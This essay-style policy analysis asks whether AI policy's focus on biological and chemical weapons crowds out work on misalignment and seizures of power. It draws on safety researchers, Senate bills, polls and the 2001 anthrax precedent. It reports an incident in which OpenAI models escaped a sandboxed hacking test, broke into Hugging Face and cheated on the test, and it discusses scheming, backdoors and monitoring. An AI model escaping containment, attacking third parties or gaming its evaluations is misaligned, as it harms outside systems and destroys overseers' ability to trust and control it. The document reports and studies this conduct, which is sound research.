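Developers are also testing whether AI can do more of the laboratory work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. A simulated laboratory leaves out much of what goes wrong in a real one. Still, if software can run the equipment, an attacker needs less practical skill.

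The most recent independent assessment, the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found the model highly capable in biology. Changes from earlier models were mixed, with no sign of a sudden jump. Most importantly, when OpenAI switched off the separate filters around the model, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a new variant that refused all of them, and the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. The help a malicious user gets therefore depends partly on whether someone tests the safeguards before release.

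There is also some evidence about real users. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". This is the company's own description, and a lot of legitimate research could support weapons development in some way. It is not evidence that anyone made a weapon. But researchers can now measure AI's help with the relevant knowledge, so only the completed attack can fairly be called "hypothetical". The critics therefore have a harder argument to make than they did in 2024, because they now have to say how much attention a real danger should get when other people are already being harmed.

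## The case from safety researchers: terrorists displaced misalignment and seizures of power

Some of the people most worried about AI catastrophes also object to the focus on weapons of mass destruction. They generally accept that a chatbot could help someone cause a pandemic, but they argue that other catastrophes are more likely or harder to prevent, and get too little effort. Ajeya Cotra, in *Ajeya's Quick takes*, puts the existential risk from AI at roughly 20–30% and from biology at roughly 1–3%. These are one researcher's guesses, but anyone who shares them will worry more about AI systems escaping human control than about terrorists with chatbots.

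### Two meanings of misuse

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. He says "misuse" covers two dangers that need different solutions. The first is that AI lets weak people or groups do enormous damage. The standard example is terrorists who use AI to design a biological weapon they could not otherwise make. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made a serious effort to produce biological weapons and failed, but a future cult might have AI to help it. Shlegeris adds that such help is a huge problem only if AI does not strengthen defenders as much as attackers.

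The other danger is that AI gives people who are already powerful far more power over everyone else. A country's leaders could use AI to overthrow its constitution, then stay in office through surveillance on a scale that is impossible today. The head of an AI company could use its most advanced systems to become dictator of the world.

Shlegeris drew this distinction in late 2024 in *Buck's Shortform*, his page of short posts. An online bibliography lists the post as *Two different meanings of “misuse”* (2019), but 2019 is the year he opened the page. The post refers readers to TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), from October of that year. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) makes a similar division. It puts cyberattacks and CBRN weapons under misuse, notes that many companies' safety policies consider them, and treats concentration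 of power as a separate family of disasters.

Filters and refusals can work against terrorists because terrorists are outsiders. The company runs the model on its own computers and decides how to train it and which answers to let through. It can train the model to refuse, leave dangerous material out of the training data, and run a classifier (a second program that looks for dangerous content) over every conversation.

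A chief executive who wanted to seize power would control those filters, and so would a government that had taken over the company. A filter for pathogens also wouldn't catch much of what a would-be dictator needs, such as help sorting through intercepted messages. A commenter called jbash told Shlegeris that theft of the models was not the main worry, because powerful people would be "fully authorized to misuse them". Shlegeris agreed and added the point to his post. He suggests, among other things, better protection against insiders and more openness about what AI companies are doing, which would make a small conspiracy harder to keep secret.

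Shlegeris thinks that many discussions of misuse blur terrorism with seizures of power. People propose safeguards that work only against terrorists but talk as though these addressed misuse in general. When challenged, they fall back on the modest claim that somebody has to stop terrorists, which hardly anyone disputes. The rest of the time they imply that their work will solve the main misuse risks, and therefore that they aren't creating large risks themselves. He fears this leads to too much investment in filters and too little in preventing seizures of power. The distinction is sound, but he names nobody who argues this way and gives no figures for the investment.

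Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, replied that refusals could be of some use even against a chief executive. If a model reliably refuses to help with a takeover, anyone who wants its help needs a version without those refusals, and the company can control who has access to such versions. This protection requires a model that recognises a takeover and refuses to take part, so a filter that looks only for weapons doesn't provide it, and Anthropic built its strongest filters for chemical and biological weapons. Roger agreed that refusals would be close to useless against ordinary abuses of power, such as a government's closer surveillance of dissidents.

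Some protections against terrorists could make seizures of power easier. Restricting the best models to a few approved organisations would keep them from terrorists, but also from most other people. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* (2026) therefore recommends starting with the physical steps an attacker would have to take, and prefers looser limits on access to models. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, targets one of these steps without giving any company or ministry more control over AI.

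### Sorting threats by who holds power

Richard Ngo's talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), which drew on his earlier research at OpenAI, suggested dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. People now use AI as a tool, but increasingly they will give it a goal and leave it to act alone. A system breaking into computers, for example, will look much the same whether a criminal gave it that goal or it developed the goal itself.

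Ngo argues that much of the technical work is the same too. A company that monitors its users for signs of an attack can use much of the same infrastructure to monitor its AI systems. Looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model suddenly change its behaviour, is similar to finding out whether a model will one day start pursuing its own aims. If Ngo is right, crowding out within AI safety is a smaller problem than it looks, because some of the money spent on stopping terrorists also helps prevent misalignment.

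He thinks the attacker's identity matters more for policy than the type of attack, and he uses bioweapons as an example. People usually imagine terrorists with a freely available model and conclude that companies should not publish their models' weights. But states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons. A state will have powerful AI whether or not companies publish theirs, so secrecy would do little to stop it. Published models might help defenders, so fear of bioweapons can also support publishing weights.

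Ngo regroups the threats around the "misaligned coalition", his term for any group of people and AI systems trying to take power illegitimately, such as a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation. He says outsiders usually don't need to know whether the people or the AI systems are in charge, and that the coalition's size matters more. People who fear small coalitions worry that AI will spread too widely, while people who fear large ones worry that too few people will control it. Ngo suspected that Democrats and Republicans would divide along this line, and he did not want AI safety to do the same.

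In Ngo's terms, the weapons frame is almost entirely about small coalitions. His definition fits the best-known bioweapons scenario badly, though, because a cult that only wants to kill as many people as possible isn't trying to take power. Publishing a model helps small groups as well as defenders, so a government that fears both terrorists and hostile states still faces a hard choice. But even a government that cared only about biological weapons would have good reason to look beyond terrorists, as Hersman and Nelson, who work in the weapons field, also argue.

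### Is stopping terrorists the easier job?

Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, compared AI companies' protections against bioweapons with their plans for other dangers. Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, which grades AI companies on safety. By August 2025, Google DeepMind and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in saying their best models might substantially help extremists, though not states, make bioweapons. So all four had to stop extremists from getting this help through their online services and from stealing the models' weights.

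He thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their filters were robust. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its filters, and he found xAI's claims dubious. Protection against theft of the models was worse. He used a scale from the think tank RAND on which the top level, SL5, means security against the most capable states. He thought models of the time needed SL3 because criminals might steal them and spread them widely. He guessed that OpenAI was only slightly above SL2.

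Yet Stein-Perlman considered this the easy part. He thought misalignment and theft by states were more important and much harder to prevent, and that the companies were much less ready for them. Anthropic had promised little more than to explain, once its systems could do the work of a junior researcher, why the risk from misaligned goals was acceptable. OpenAI's plan allowed both reasonable and confused ways of showing that a system was safe. xAI planned to measure how often its model lied or flattered people, which would miss a system that schemed subtly. Theft also makes misalignment harder to deal with. If rivals can immediately steal a model that speeds up AI research, its developer can't slow down to work on safety without falling behind.

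He ranked misuse through online services low for several reasons. One company's filters achieve little while other capable models have weaker protections, and companies already know more or less how to build good filters. He also expected everyone to notice that misuse was serious before it became catastrophic, and companies could then stop offering the models widely. That last argument is more convincing for cyberattacks than for biology, because cybercrime would probably grow over many incidents, while the first successful release of an engineered virus might itself be catastrophic.

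Stein-Perlman also predicted that companies would probably abandon their plans for strong security because of the cost. Six months later, Anthropic (2026) replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework that linked its models' abilities to the safeguards they needed. Most people had understood the old policy to mean that Anthropic would protect its most capable future models from theft by state-backed groups, or pause if it could not. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the revision, reported that the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of models reaching that level of ability within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without drastically slowing development. The new policy turns such measures into recommendations for the whole industry.

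Stein-Perlman was right that security against states is much harder. But a company would probably finish the easier work on bioweapons first in any case, so the difference in difficulty doesn't show that this work delayed security against states. His account gives more support to Shlegeris's worry about neglect. Stein-Perlman describes the companies' frameworks as covering misuse through online services, misalignment and theft, a list that omits a seizure of power by a company's own leaders.

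### Competition for staff, computing power and political support

The best evidence that weapons work took effort from other safety work comes from inside Anthropic. Karnofsky describes the work of making its models resist attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized new classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy. Engineers then had to fit the classifiers into products and keep running costs low. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who should get an exemption, and worked with partner companies to ensure they ran the same filters. Many of these people were busy and had other priorities. Karnofsky is unsure whether the goal was worth "all of the energy and prioritization it got".

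He doesn't say that misalignment research lost out, though. The alternatives he mentions are moderate protection against a wider range of misuse and better everyday computer security. But he warns that policies of this kind can divert safety-minded staff from what should be their top priorities. He had pushed for about a year to replace the old policy, which gave him a reason to stress its faults.

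In 2025, Dave Orr, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards team, advertised for machine-learning specialists in *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*. A commenter replied that most people who could do these jobs could do something even better, such as work on misalignment, which the commenter considered a greater risk and further from being solved. The commenter also argued that Anthropic's filters would do nothing about other companies' models. Orr agreed that alignment was extremely important but said that companies influence one another, and that Anthropic's work had influenced him when he was at Google DeepMind.

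The commenter's assumption that the same people could work on either problem is only partly true. The advertisement said that applicants needed no experience in safety, and someone who left an ordinary technology job to build filters was not taken from misalignment research. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that Anthropic was recruiting experts in particular catastrophic harms, with pay in the mid- to upper-$200,000s. That money could have paid for alignment researchers, but few weapons specialists could have become alignment researchers.

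There is no direct evidence that weapons work took resources from misalignment research. None of these writers gives a figure for the staff, money or computing power diverted. Anthropic runs classifiers on every exchange with its Opus models. This must use a good deal of computing power, but it is part of the cost of serving customers, and nobody has shown that misalignment research would otherwise have received that computing power. The complaints are also much more about safeguards than about tests of what a model can do.

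Some people who fear misalignment want effort to move toward biosecurity. Despite her own estimates of the risks, Cotra argued that a number of capable generalists should probably leave AI safety and policy for biosecurity, which was more neglected and had more straightforward work to do. She was writing about biosecurity in general rather than tests of AI models, but her advice is still awkward for anyone who thinks fear of bioweapons has drawn people away from AI safety.

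Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that people who fear extinction too often talk to politicians about milder dangers. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest of them suggested that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official was already more worried about AI systems that improve themselves and then wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares thinks such timid talk is useless at best, because it doesn't direct attention to the real problem, and harmful at worst, because listeners sense that the speaker is holding something back.

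His main example is SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. Soares had advised its drafters, some of them friends, to be much more explicit about the threat of extinction. After the veto, one of these friends concluded that a slightly weaker bill might have passed, but Soares concluded that politicians had taken it for ordinary regulation of a new industry, because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports. He admits that the episode fits both views.

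He finds better evidence in the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. But praising a book is a much smaller commitment than voting for a law, and the members of Congress who liked it in private would not endorse it in public. The dinner is also weak evidence that the focus on weapons crowded out other concerns, because talk of weapons had evidently not stopped that official from worrying about superintelligence.

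### What weapons work does for misalignment

Defenders of weapons work reply that it has prepared companies for other dangers. Karnofsky says that Anthropic built "muscles" that should be useful against more serious misuse in future. For example, staff writing the company's published report on its safeguards had to collect evidence from many teams and identify the weakest points. When someone later proposed a change to the filters, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the report's next update. A company could apply the same habit to misalignment. One commenter on Orr's advertisement thought such benefits for work on misalignment were the main reason to do weapons work at all, but advised people worried about misalignment to join Anthropic's alignment team by default.

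This reply is more convincing about organisation than about measurement. Tests of biological knowledge measure what a model can do when asked for help. Researchers need different experiments to study misalignment, because it concerns what a model does without being asked, perhaps only when there are signs that nobody will notice.

Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's sense of urgency faded once the company turned to its harder standards. He says staff felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the same incentive, which arose because crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause.

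A misaligned system might also use a weapon itself, in which case tests of a model's biological abilities help with both dangers. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) defines such tests as measuring what a model could enable someone to accomplish or, in some cases, what the model itself could accomplish. It also describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

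The incident involved hacking rather than a CBRN weapon, but it strengthens the case for testing abilities, because the models used a dangerous skill without a criminal directing them. It doesn't help the case for filters, since a filter that looks for customers with questions about pathogens would not have protected Hugging Face. The usual biological tests also miss part of the danger. They compare novices who have AI with novices who don't, so a person always supplies the persistence and the physical work. A misaligned system would have to plan for itself and find people or machines to act for it, and a novice's test score is little evidence of whether it could.

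The other defence is that near-term misuse is easier to measure, though biological risk is not easy to measure either. Amodei made a similar point in 2023 when he called existential risk too abstract for policy. Researchers can count correct answers about virology and compare people who have a chatbot with people who don't, but it is much harder to count how often a model conceals its aims. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the companies' tests and found that models soon reach the top scores on biology benchmarks, and that it is uncertain what those scores mean for real attacks. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, more than nine months after it tightened its safeguards as a precaution and despite a well-funded randomised trial.

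Ease of measurement is a sensible reason to start with weapons, but also a reason to expect some crowding out. A company can set a target for its filters, meet it and publish the result, while nobody knows what it would take to finish the work on misalignment. Karnofsky saw something similar at Anthropic with security. Staff worked hard towards strong filters because the goal was achievable, but protecting models from states seemed so daunting and abstract that they were left to choose between efforts unlikely to succeed and gradual improvement.

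## The case for the frame: it won support for overseeing frontier AI at all

The defence of the weapons frame, that there would be little oversight of frontier AI without it, has three steps:

1. Security officials and conservatives already accept that weapons of mass destruction are a danger, so the frame brings in supporters whom talk of bias or rogue AI would not.
2. Those supporters help to pass oversight of frontier AI.
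3. The oversight then serves other purposes too.

If all of this is true, the weapons frame helped efforts to address other AI harms rather than crowding them out. Whether rules about weapons serve other purposes depends on how legislators word them. Researchers can check the other claims against bills, polls and experiments.

The appeal to both parties is deliberate. In a paper on AI and chemical and biological weapons, the Future of Life Institute (2024) pointed out that American leaders "from both sides of the political spectrum" had invested in biosecurity for two decades, and that COVID-19 had made the threat of pandemics plain. A campaigner who starts from this shared concern only has to persuade a conservative senator that AI could make a pandemic more likely.

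### Four senators and a licence

The best example is a framework proposed in April 2024 by four US senators: Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed, and independent Angus King. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Reed's office, calls it the first framework in Congress to deal exclusively with extreme risks from advanced AI.

The senators' reasons were nearly all about security. Romney wanted to stop "foreign adversaries and bad actors" from using AI to cause widespread harm. Moran spoke of national security risks and of keeping a competitive edge over adversaries. King named biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Reed mentioned "ethical issues" but quickly turned to catastrophic ones. None of the four mentioned discrimination, jobs or AI systems escaping control.

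What they proposed was strong. According to the text in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), part of a database of AI policy documents, it would have worked like this:

- Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would report big purchases and vet their customers, especially foreign ones.
- Developers would notify an oversight body before training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order. They would have to build in safeguards and protect the model from theft.
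- Before release, each model would need a licence. A low-risk model might get one that allowed its developer to publish the weights, and a riskier model one that allowed only vetted customers.

A compulsory licence for software was a big step for a former Republican presidential nominee to support, and it went further than the order of June 2026. But the licence was narrow in scope. The evaluation "would only consider" safeguards against the four threats King had named, so a model that discriminated against half the population could still have qualified for a licence.

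The four senators turned the framework into a bill that December, with the Democrat Maggie Hassan as a fifth sponsor. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, under an official with experience in national security. The office would have set standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, but those standards "shall only address" CBRN and cyber risks. The regular review of which models the law covered would also have depended on those risks. The bill left one way to widen the scope, by requiring the office to study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" at least every two years and report to Congress.

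People who feared worse things than terrorism also welcomed the bill. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said it "builds a bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress", according to ARI's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. The case for the frame is that it provided this bipartisan starting point. Carson also called the bill the first comprehensive legislation on existential risks from AI, although its tests covered only weapons and cyberattacks. In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, director Jason Green-Lowe called it the first federal bill to provide for robust oversight of frontier AI.

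The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares leads, had tried to widen the proposal much earlier, in comments to Romney's office in May 2024. MIRI (2024) called the framework "an excellent first step". It mainly asked that developers also test for misalignment, which it called risks from "model autonomy", and that they test during training as well as before release, because a model could do damage inside the company. The senators' December bill, seven months later, applied its red-teaming standards to development and training but didn't add misalignment. Its definition of red-teaming covered a model's unexpected behaviour only where this related to CBRN or cyber risks.

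The bill, which is the best example of the coalition, attracted two Republican sponsors but also did not pass. Its sponsors introduced it about two weeks before that Congress ended, Romney was retiring, and AGORA now lists it as defunct.

It is also hard to say whether the frame persuaded those two Republicans. The bill's findings cite a Senate subcommittee hearing in September 2023, where witnesses said that advanced AI could help create extreme security risks and that the government might lack the powers to respond. Hassan chaired that subcommittee and Romney was its senior Republican. The senators heard this testimony and then spent months on a framework, which suggests that it persuaded them. But they may have already wanted some oversight and chosen weapons as the least contentious reason for it. Seeing how Romney and Moran responded to the same licence with a different justification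 would help distinguish these explanations, but nobody offered them that version.

### Karnofsky's tripwire

Romney's coalition brought together Republicans and Democrats. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who later rewrote Anthropic's policy, wanted to bring together people who expected dangerous AI soon and people who expected it late or never.

An if-then commitment says that if a model has a certain ability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they aren't ready. Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea in 2023, used weapons as his worked example. In his example, the "if", or tripwire, is that the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging CBRN weapon. He suggested that the person might have a college education,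 $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and that a substantial chance might be anything above 10%.

Under the "then" clause, the developer must reliably prevent even a determined user from getting the advice and make it very unlikely that a terrorist group could steal the weights. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even store it.

People can support this without agreeing on whether such a model will ever exist. Those who think one is a year away can support it because it will soon force companies to add protections, and those who think there will never be one can support it because it will never require much more than some tests.

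Weapons suit this design unusually well because researchers can specify the attacker, the attacker's resources and what counts as success. Karnofsky admitted that the ideal experiment, in which volunteers try to make and release a real weapon, was out of the question. But researchers could use a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, or have a human expert play the part of a future model and see which steps a novice needed help with.

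Karnofsky also listed harms that if-then commitments don't suit, in particular those that build up over many small incidents rather than a few catastrophes. He gave no examples, but hiring discrimination fits the description, since it happens one applicant at a time. So does much of the likely damage to jobs. A government that regulated AI mainly through if-then commitments would therefore leave these harms out even if it cared about them. But he noted that strong security for model weights would help against many threats, including some nobody has thought of yet. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

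This version of the argument has stronger evidence behind it than the Senate bill. GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and reports that the frameworks became a foundation for regulating frontier AI, including in California. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (February 2026), Karnofsky judged that requiring companies to have such a policy was a substantial part of the most promising regulation that had passed or come close to passing. But he didn't think any government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections, or a pause. In his experience, policymakers cared enormously about what was feasible without slowing the industry, so it was much easier to require what companies already did.

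Oversight did pass, in a fairly weak form, but it is less clear that it needed conservative support. Democrats hold large majorities in California's legislature and could have passed a frontier law without Republican votes. The frame may have helped there by giving companies something definite to write policies about, which is different from winning over Republican senators like Romney and Moran.

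### Do weapons persuade conservatives?

There is decent evidence that talking about bias loses conservative support. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) analysed surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023. Republicans were significantly less supportive than Democrats of bias audits for hiring software and of retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI. They were also less supportive of regulating AI in general, and the link with party was about as strong for general regulation as for bias audits (coefficients of −0.36 and −0.39). Republican officials' resistance to bias audits may therefore have had less to do with bias than with regulation. If so, talking about something other than bias would not necessarily win them over.

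*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of messages. It tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons had modest appeal overall, and those about existential risk came last. But the weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, roughly as defenders of the frame would predict. A campaigner who wants conservatives to worry about an AI catastrophe should probably talk about weapons rather than extinction.

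Because people had to choose between messages, a theme could rank high without changing anyone's mind, or rank low while still persuading everyone a little. The study had no comparison group that saw no message, so it can't show whether the weapons messages increased support for regulation.

Three of the four authors, including Trippenbach, work for organisations that want more public action on AI. Their paper recommends starting with jobs and children, using the resulting pressure to win independent audits, liability rules and tests before release, and then relying on these to reduce catastrophic risks as well. They concede that this "spillover" is not guaranteed. The recommendation is awkward for the weapons frame because it is the same three-step argument with a different first step, and the messages about jobs and children were more popular in their own results.

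Polls let us look at regulation itself. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters about several proposals. These results are from AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026):

| What the question asked about | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests of AI models for security risks such as bioweapons and nuclear attacks | 59% | 56% | 65% |
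| A formal safety review before release, with no weapons mentioned | 65% | 64% | 66% |
| More safety review for risks such as bioweapons and nuclear attacks, rather than more help for companies to innovate | 69% | 74% | 62% |
| Required rather than voluntary review | 65% | 70% | 62% |
| Congress ensuring that the risk of losing control of AI is addressed | 84% | 87% | 82% |

Republicans were clearly more supportive than Democrats on the first question, as defenders of the frame would expect. But Democrats led by 12 points on the third question, which names the same weapons, and Republicans supported a formal safety review just as much when the question left weapons out. The pollsters didn't assign the wordings at random, and the questions differed in many other ways, so the poll can't isolate the effect of the word "bioweapons". The first question also described tests that the federal government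 was already working on under Trump. Since 94% of the Democrats in the sample disapproved of him, they may have had doubts about who would be doing the testing.

The last row shows 82% of Republicans agreeing, which is evidence against the idea that talk of rogue AI puts conservatives off. The figure is probably too high, because the question gave no opposing argument and people tend to agree with statements that sound sensible, but it is still far from rejection.

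*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research company Engagious, comes closer to showing what changes minds. In July and August 2026, the company ran focus groups in which liberals and conservatives reacted moment by moment to messages about AI. In the first round, participants supported six policies, including government testing, incident reports and an off switch, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. That round's script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not.

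For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophic risks no longer seemed like scaremongering. So a story about an AI system acting on its own, which conservatives supposedly won't listen to, made the danger real to them. The comparison is imperfect because Engagious also changed other parts of the script and admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction. But it suggests that citing a real event matters more than choosing between weapons and rogue AI.

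The focus groups offer the weapons frame some support. Conservatives accepted regulation only grudgingly, and they preferred specific measures to "more regulation". A test for one named danger is very specific. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, an Oxford master's dissertation, points the same way. In its experiment with 1,200 Americans, fear raised people's sense of risk, but showing that regulation could work seemed to matter even more for their support of it. The frame's advantage may be that it gives officials a definite job to do.

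By 2026 most conservatives already thought AI was risky. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 84.2% of Republicans and 85.2% of Democrats saw at least some risk to society. But the survey doesn't show what conservatives would have accepted in 2023, when few people had used a chatbot and no AI model had broken into a computer system. It also polled voters, while the argument for the frame is mostly about officials. The frame may have mattered a great deal to a few senators and generals in 2023, even if it mattered very little to the public by 2026.

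In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng objects to choosing messages this way. He criticises groups that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. By his account, a large British study found that extinction had largely failed as a message and that AI-enabled warfare worked better. Ng respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but not those who switch to another danger because it polls well. He fears a repeat of what happened with nuclear power, where exaggerated fears held back a technology that would have saved lives. His objection has some force against people who talk about bioweapons only because they can't get a hearing for misalignment, a practice Soares also complains about. It doesn't apply to someone like Casagrande, who spent a career on biological weapons.

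### Do AI worries help one another?

The coalition argument rests on a more general claim, that concern about one AI harm usually brings more concern, or at least more useful policy, for the others. The national security specialist Heather Ashby argued for this early on in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*. She placed bioweapons and nuclear weapons on one side and biased facial recognition and deepfakes on the other, and wanted governments to deal with both. But she dismisses the problem of limited resources rather than solving it.

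Arvind Narayanan's change of mind is more telling. Narayanan, who wrote *AI Snake Oil* with Kapoor, used to think that catastrophic risks distracted from present ones, but has since said he was wrong. He accepts Hoes and Gilardi's finding that individuals weren't distracted, and he doesn't think advocacy groups have been either. He argues that since Biden's 2023 order, the AI safety and AI ethics camps have often benefited from each other's work, even though they have generally been unwilling to work together.

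The AI Whistleblower Protection Act shows how this can happen. Republican Chuck Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons introduced the bill to protect AI company employees who report dangers to the government. AIPI described it to voters as covering both national security risks and violations of the law in general. It would presumably protect an engineer who reported illegal discrimination as well as one who reported that a model gave good advice on anthrax. Support was 68% among Democrats and 70% among Republicans.

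The weakness in this argument is that supporters who join for security reasons may resist anything wider. The best evidence is in the senators' framework and bill, which both used the word "only" to limit their requirements to a fixed list of threats, the framework for its licence and the bill for its red-teaming standards. The senators might have agreed to add misalignment or discrimination later. But Republican support may have depended on the narrow scope, in which case trying to widen it would have risked losing the coalition.

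Security can also become a reason not to regulate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they create a "nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". It cites what companies told the Trump administration in 2025 while officials were preparing the AI Action Plan. Amazon, for example, wrote that economic and national security were best served by policies that "enhance technological dynamism and open markets". The same tension appears in the title of the Senate bill, which refers to preserving American dominance.

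The argument that security requires deregulation seems to have more support among companies and officials than among the voters they invoke. In AIPI's poll, 71% of respondents, and 74% of Republicans, said that keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving the country's strategic advantage mattered more than giving developers freedom to innovate. Some conservative men in the focus groups worried that the United States would restrict itself while China remained free, but most of them wanted a binding international agreement rather than no rules.

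### What fear of anthrax paid for

The United States has tried something similar before. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people and sickened 17 others. State and local health departments had been underfunded for decades, and public health leaders saw a chance to repair them. They reasoned that a laboratory that can identify anthrax can identify other germs, and that an epidemiologist hired to watch for an attack will also notice a measles outbreak. In 2002 the federal government gave states and cities about $1 billion to prepare.

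With the money, health departments hired epidemiologists, improved their laboratories and set up ways to alert doctors and hospitals at night and at weekends. They used all of this against SARS in 2003 and swine flu in 2009. The vaccine that American clinics gave against mpox in 2022 existed largely because the government had wanted a safer smallpox vaccine in case of a biological attack.

The smallpox vaccination campaign went much worse. In December 2002 President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate health workers who would respond to an attack. Officials hoped for about half a million volunteers at first and millions of other emergency workers later. Fewer than 40,000 civilians took part. The vaccine had known dangers, some recipients developed inflammation of the heart, and people it harmed had no proper compensation at first. Many health workers also doubted that an attack was likely.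 Local health departments had to take nurses and other staff away from routine work to run the clinics. The campaign left the country with a small group of vaccinated responders and some practice at organising mass vaccination.

Scientists argued about displacement in much the same terms as people who work on AI do now. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists complained in an open letter to the director of the National Institutes of Health that grants for research on likely weapons, such as anthrax and plague, had multiplied while grants for other disease-causing microbes had fallen by about a quarter. Officials replied that the biodefence money from Congress was extra and would not otherwise have gone to ordinary microbiology. Both could be right, because new money can increase total funding and still draw good researchers away from their existing work.

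Funding also fell as the fear faded. By 2020 the main federal grant for public health emergencies had dropped from about $940 million to about $675 million a year, before adjusting for inflation, and many health departments had fewer staff when COVID-19 arrived than they'd had a decade earlier.

On the whole, the precedent supports the idea that fear of a weapon can lead to funding for something more useful. But the health departments that received the anthrax money already had a duty to deal with measles, flu and other diseases, so their new staff could work on those without asking permission. The office in the Senate bill would have started with CBRN and cyber risks, and it would have needed a new law before it could require tests for anything else.

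## Whether fear of catastrophe reduces concern for present harms

If talk of catastrophe distracts the public, people who have just read about an AI catastrophe should worry less about biased software or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on about 10,800 people. Their study is the most direct evidence of how such stories affect readers' concerns, although the stories were about existential risk, not weapons.

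### Three experiments with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and each sample was balanced by gender and political ideology.

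Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group saw five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short opening text. A second group saw five about immediate risks, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. They started from real news items and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

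Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this "capability" question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. The second study therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third study asked all three questions.

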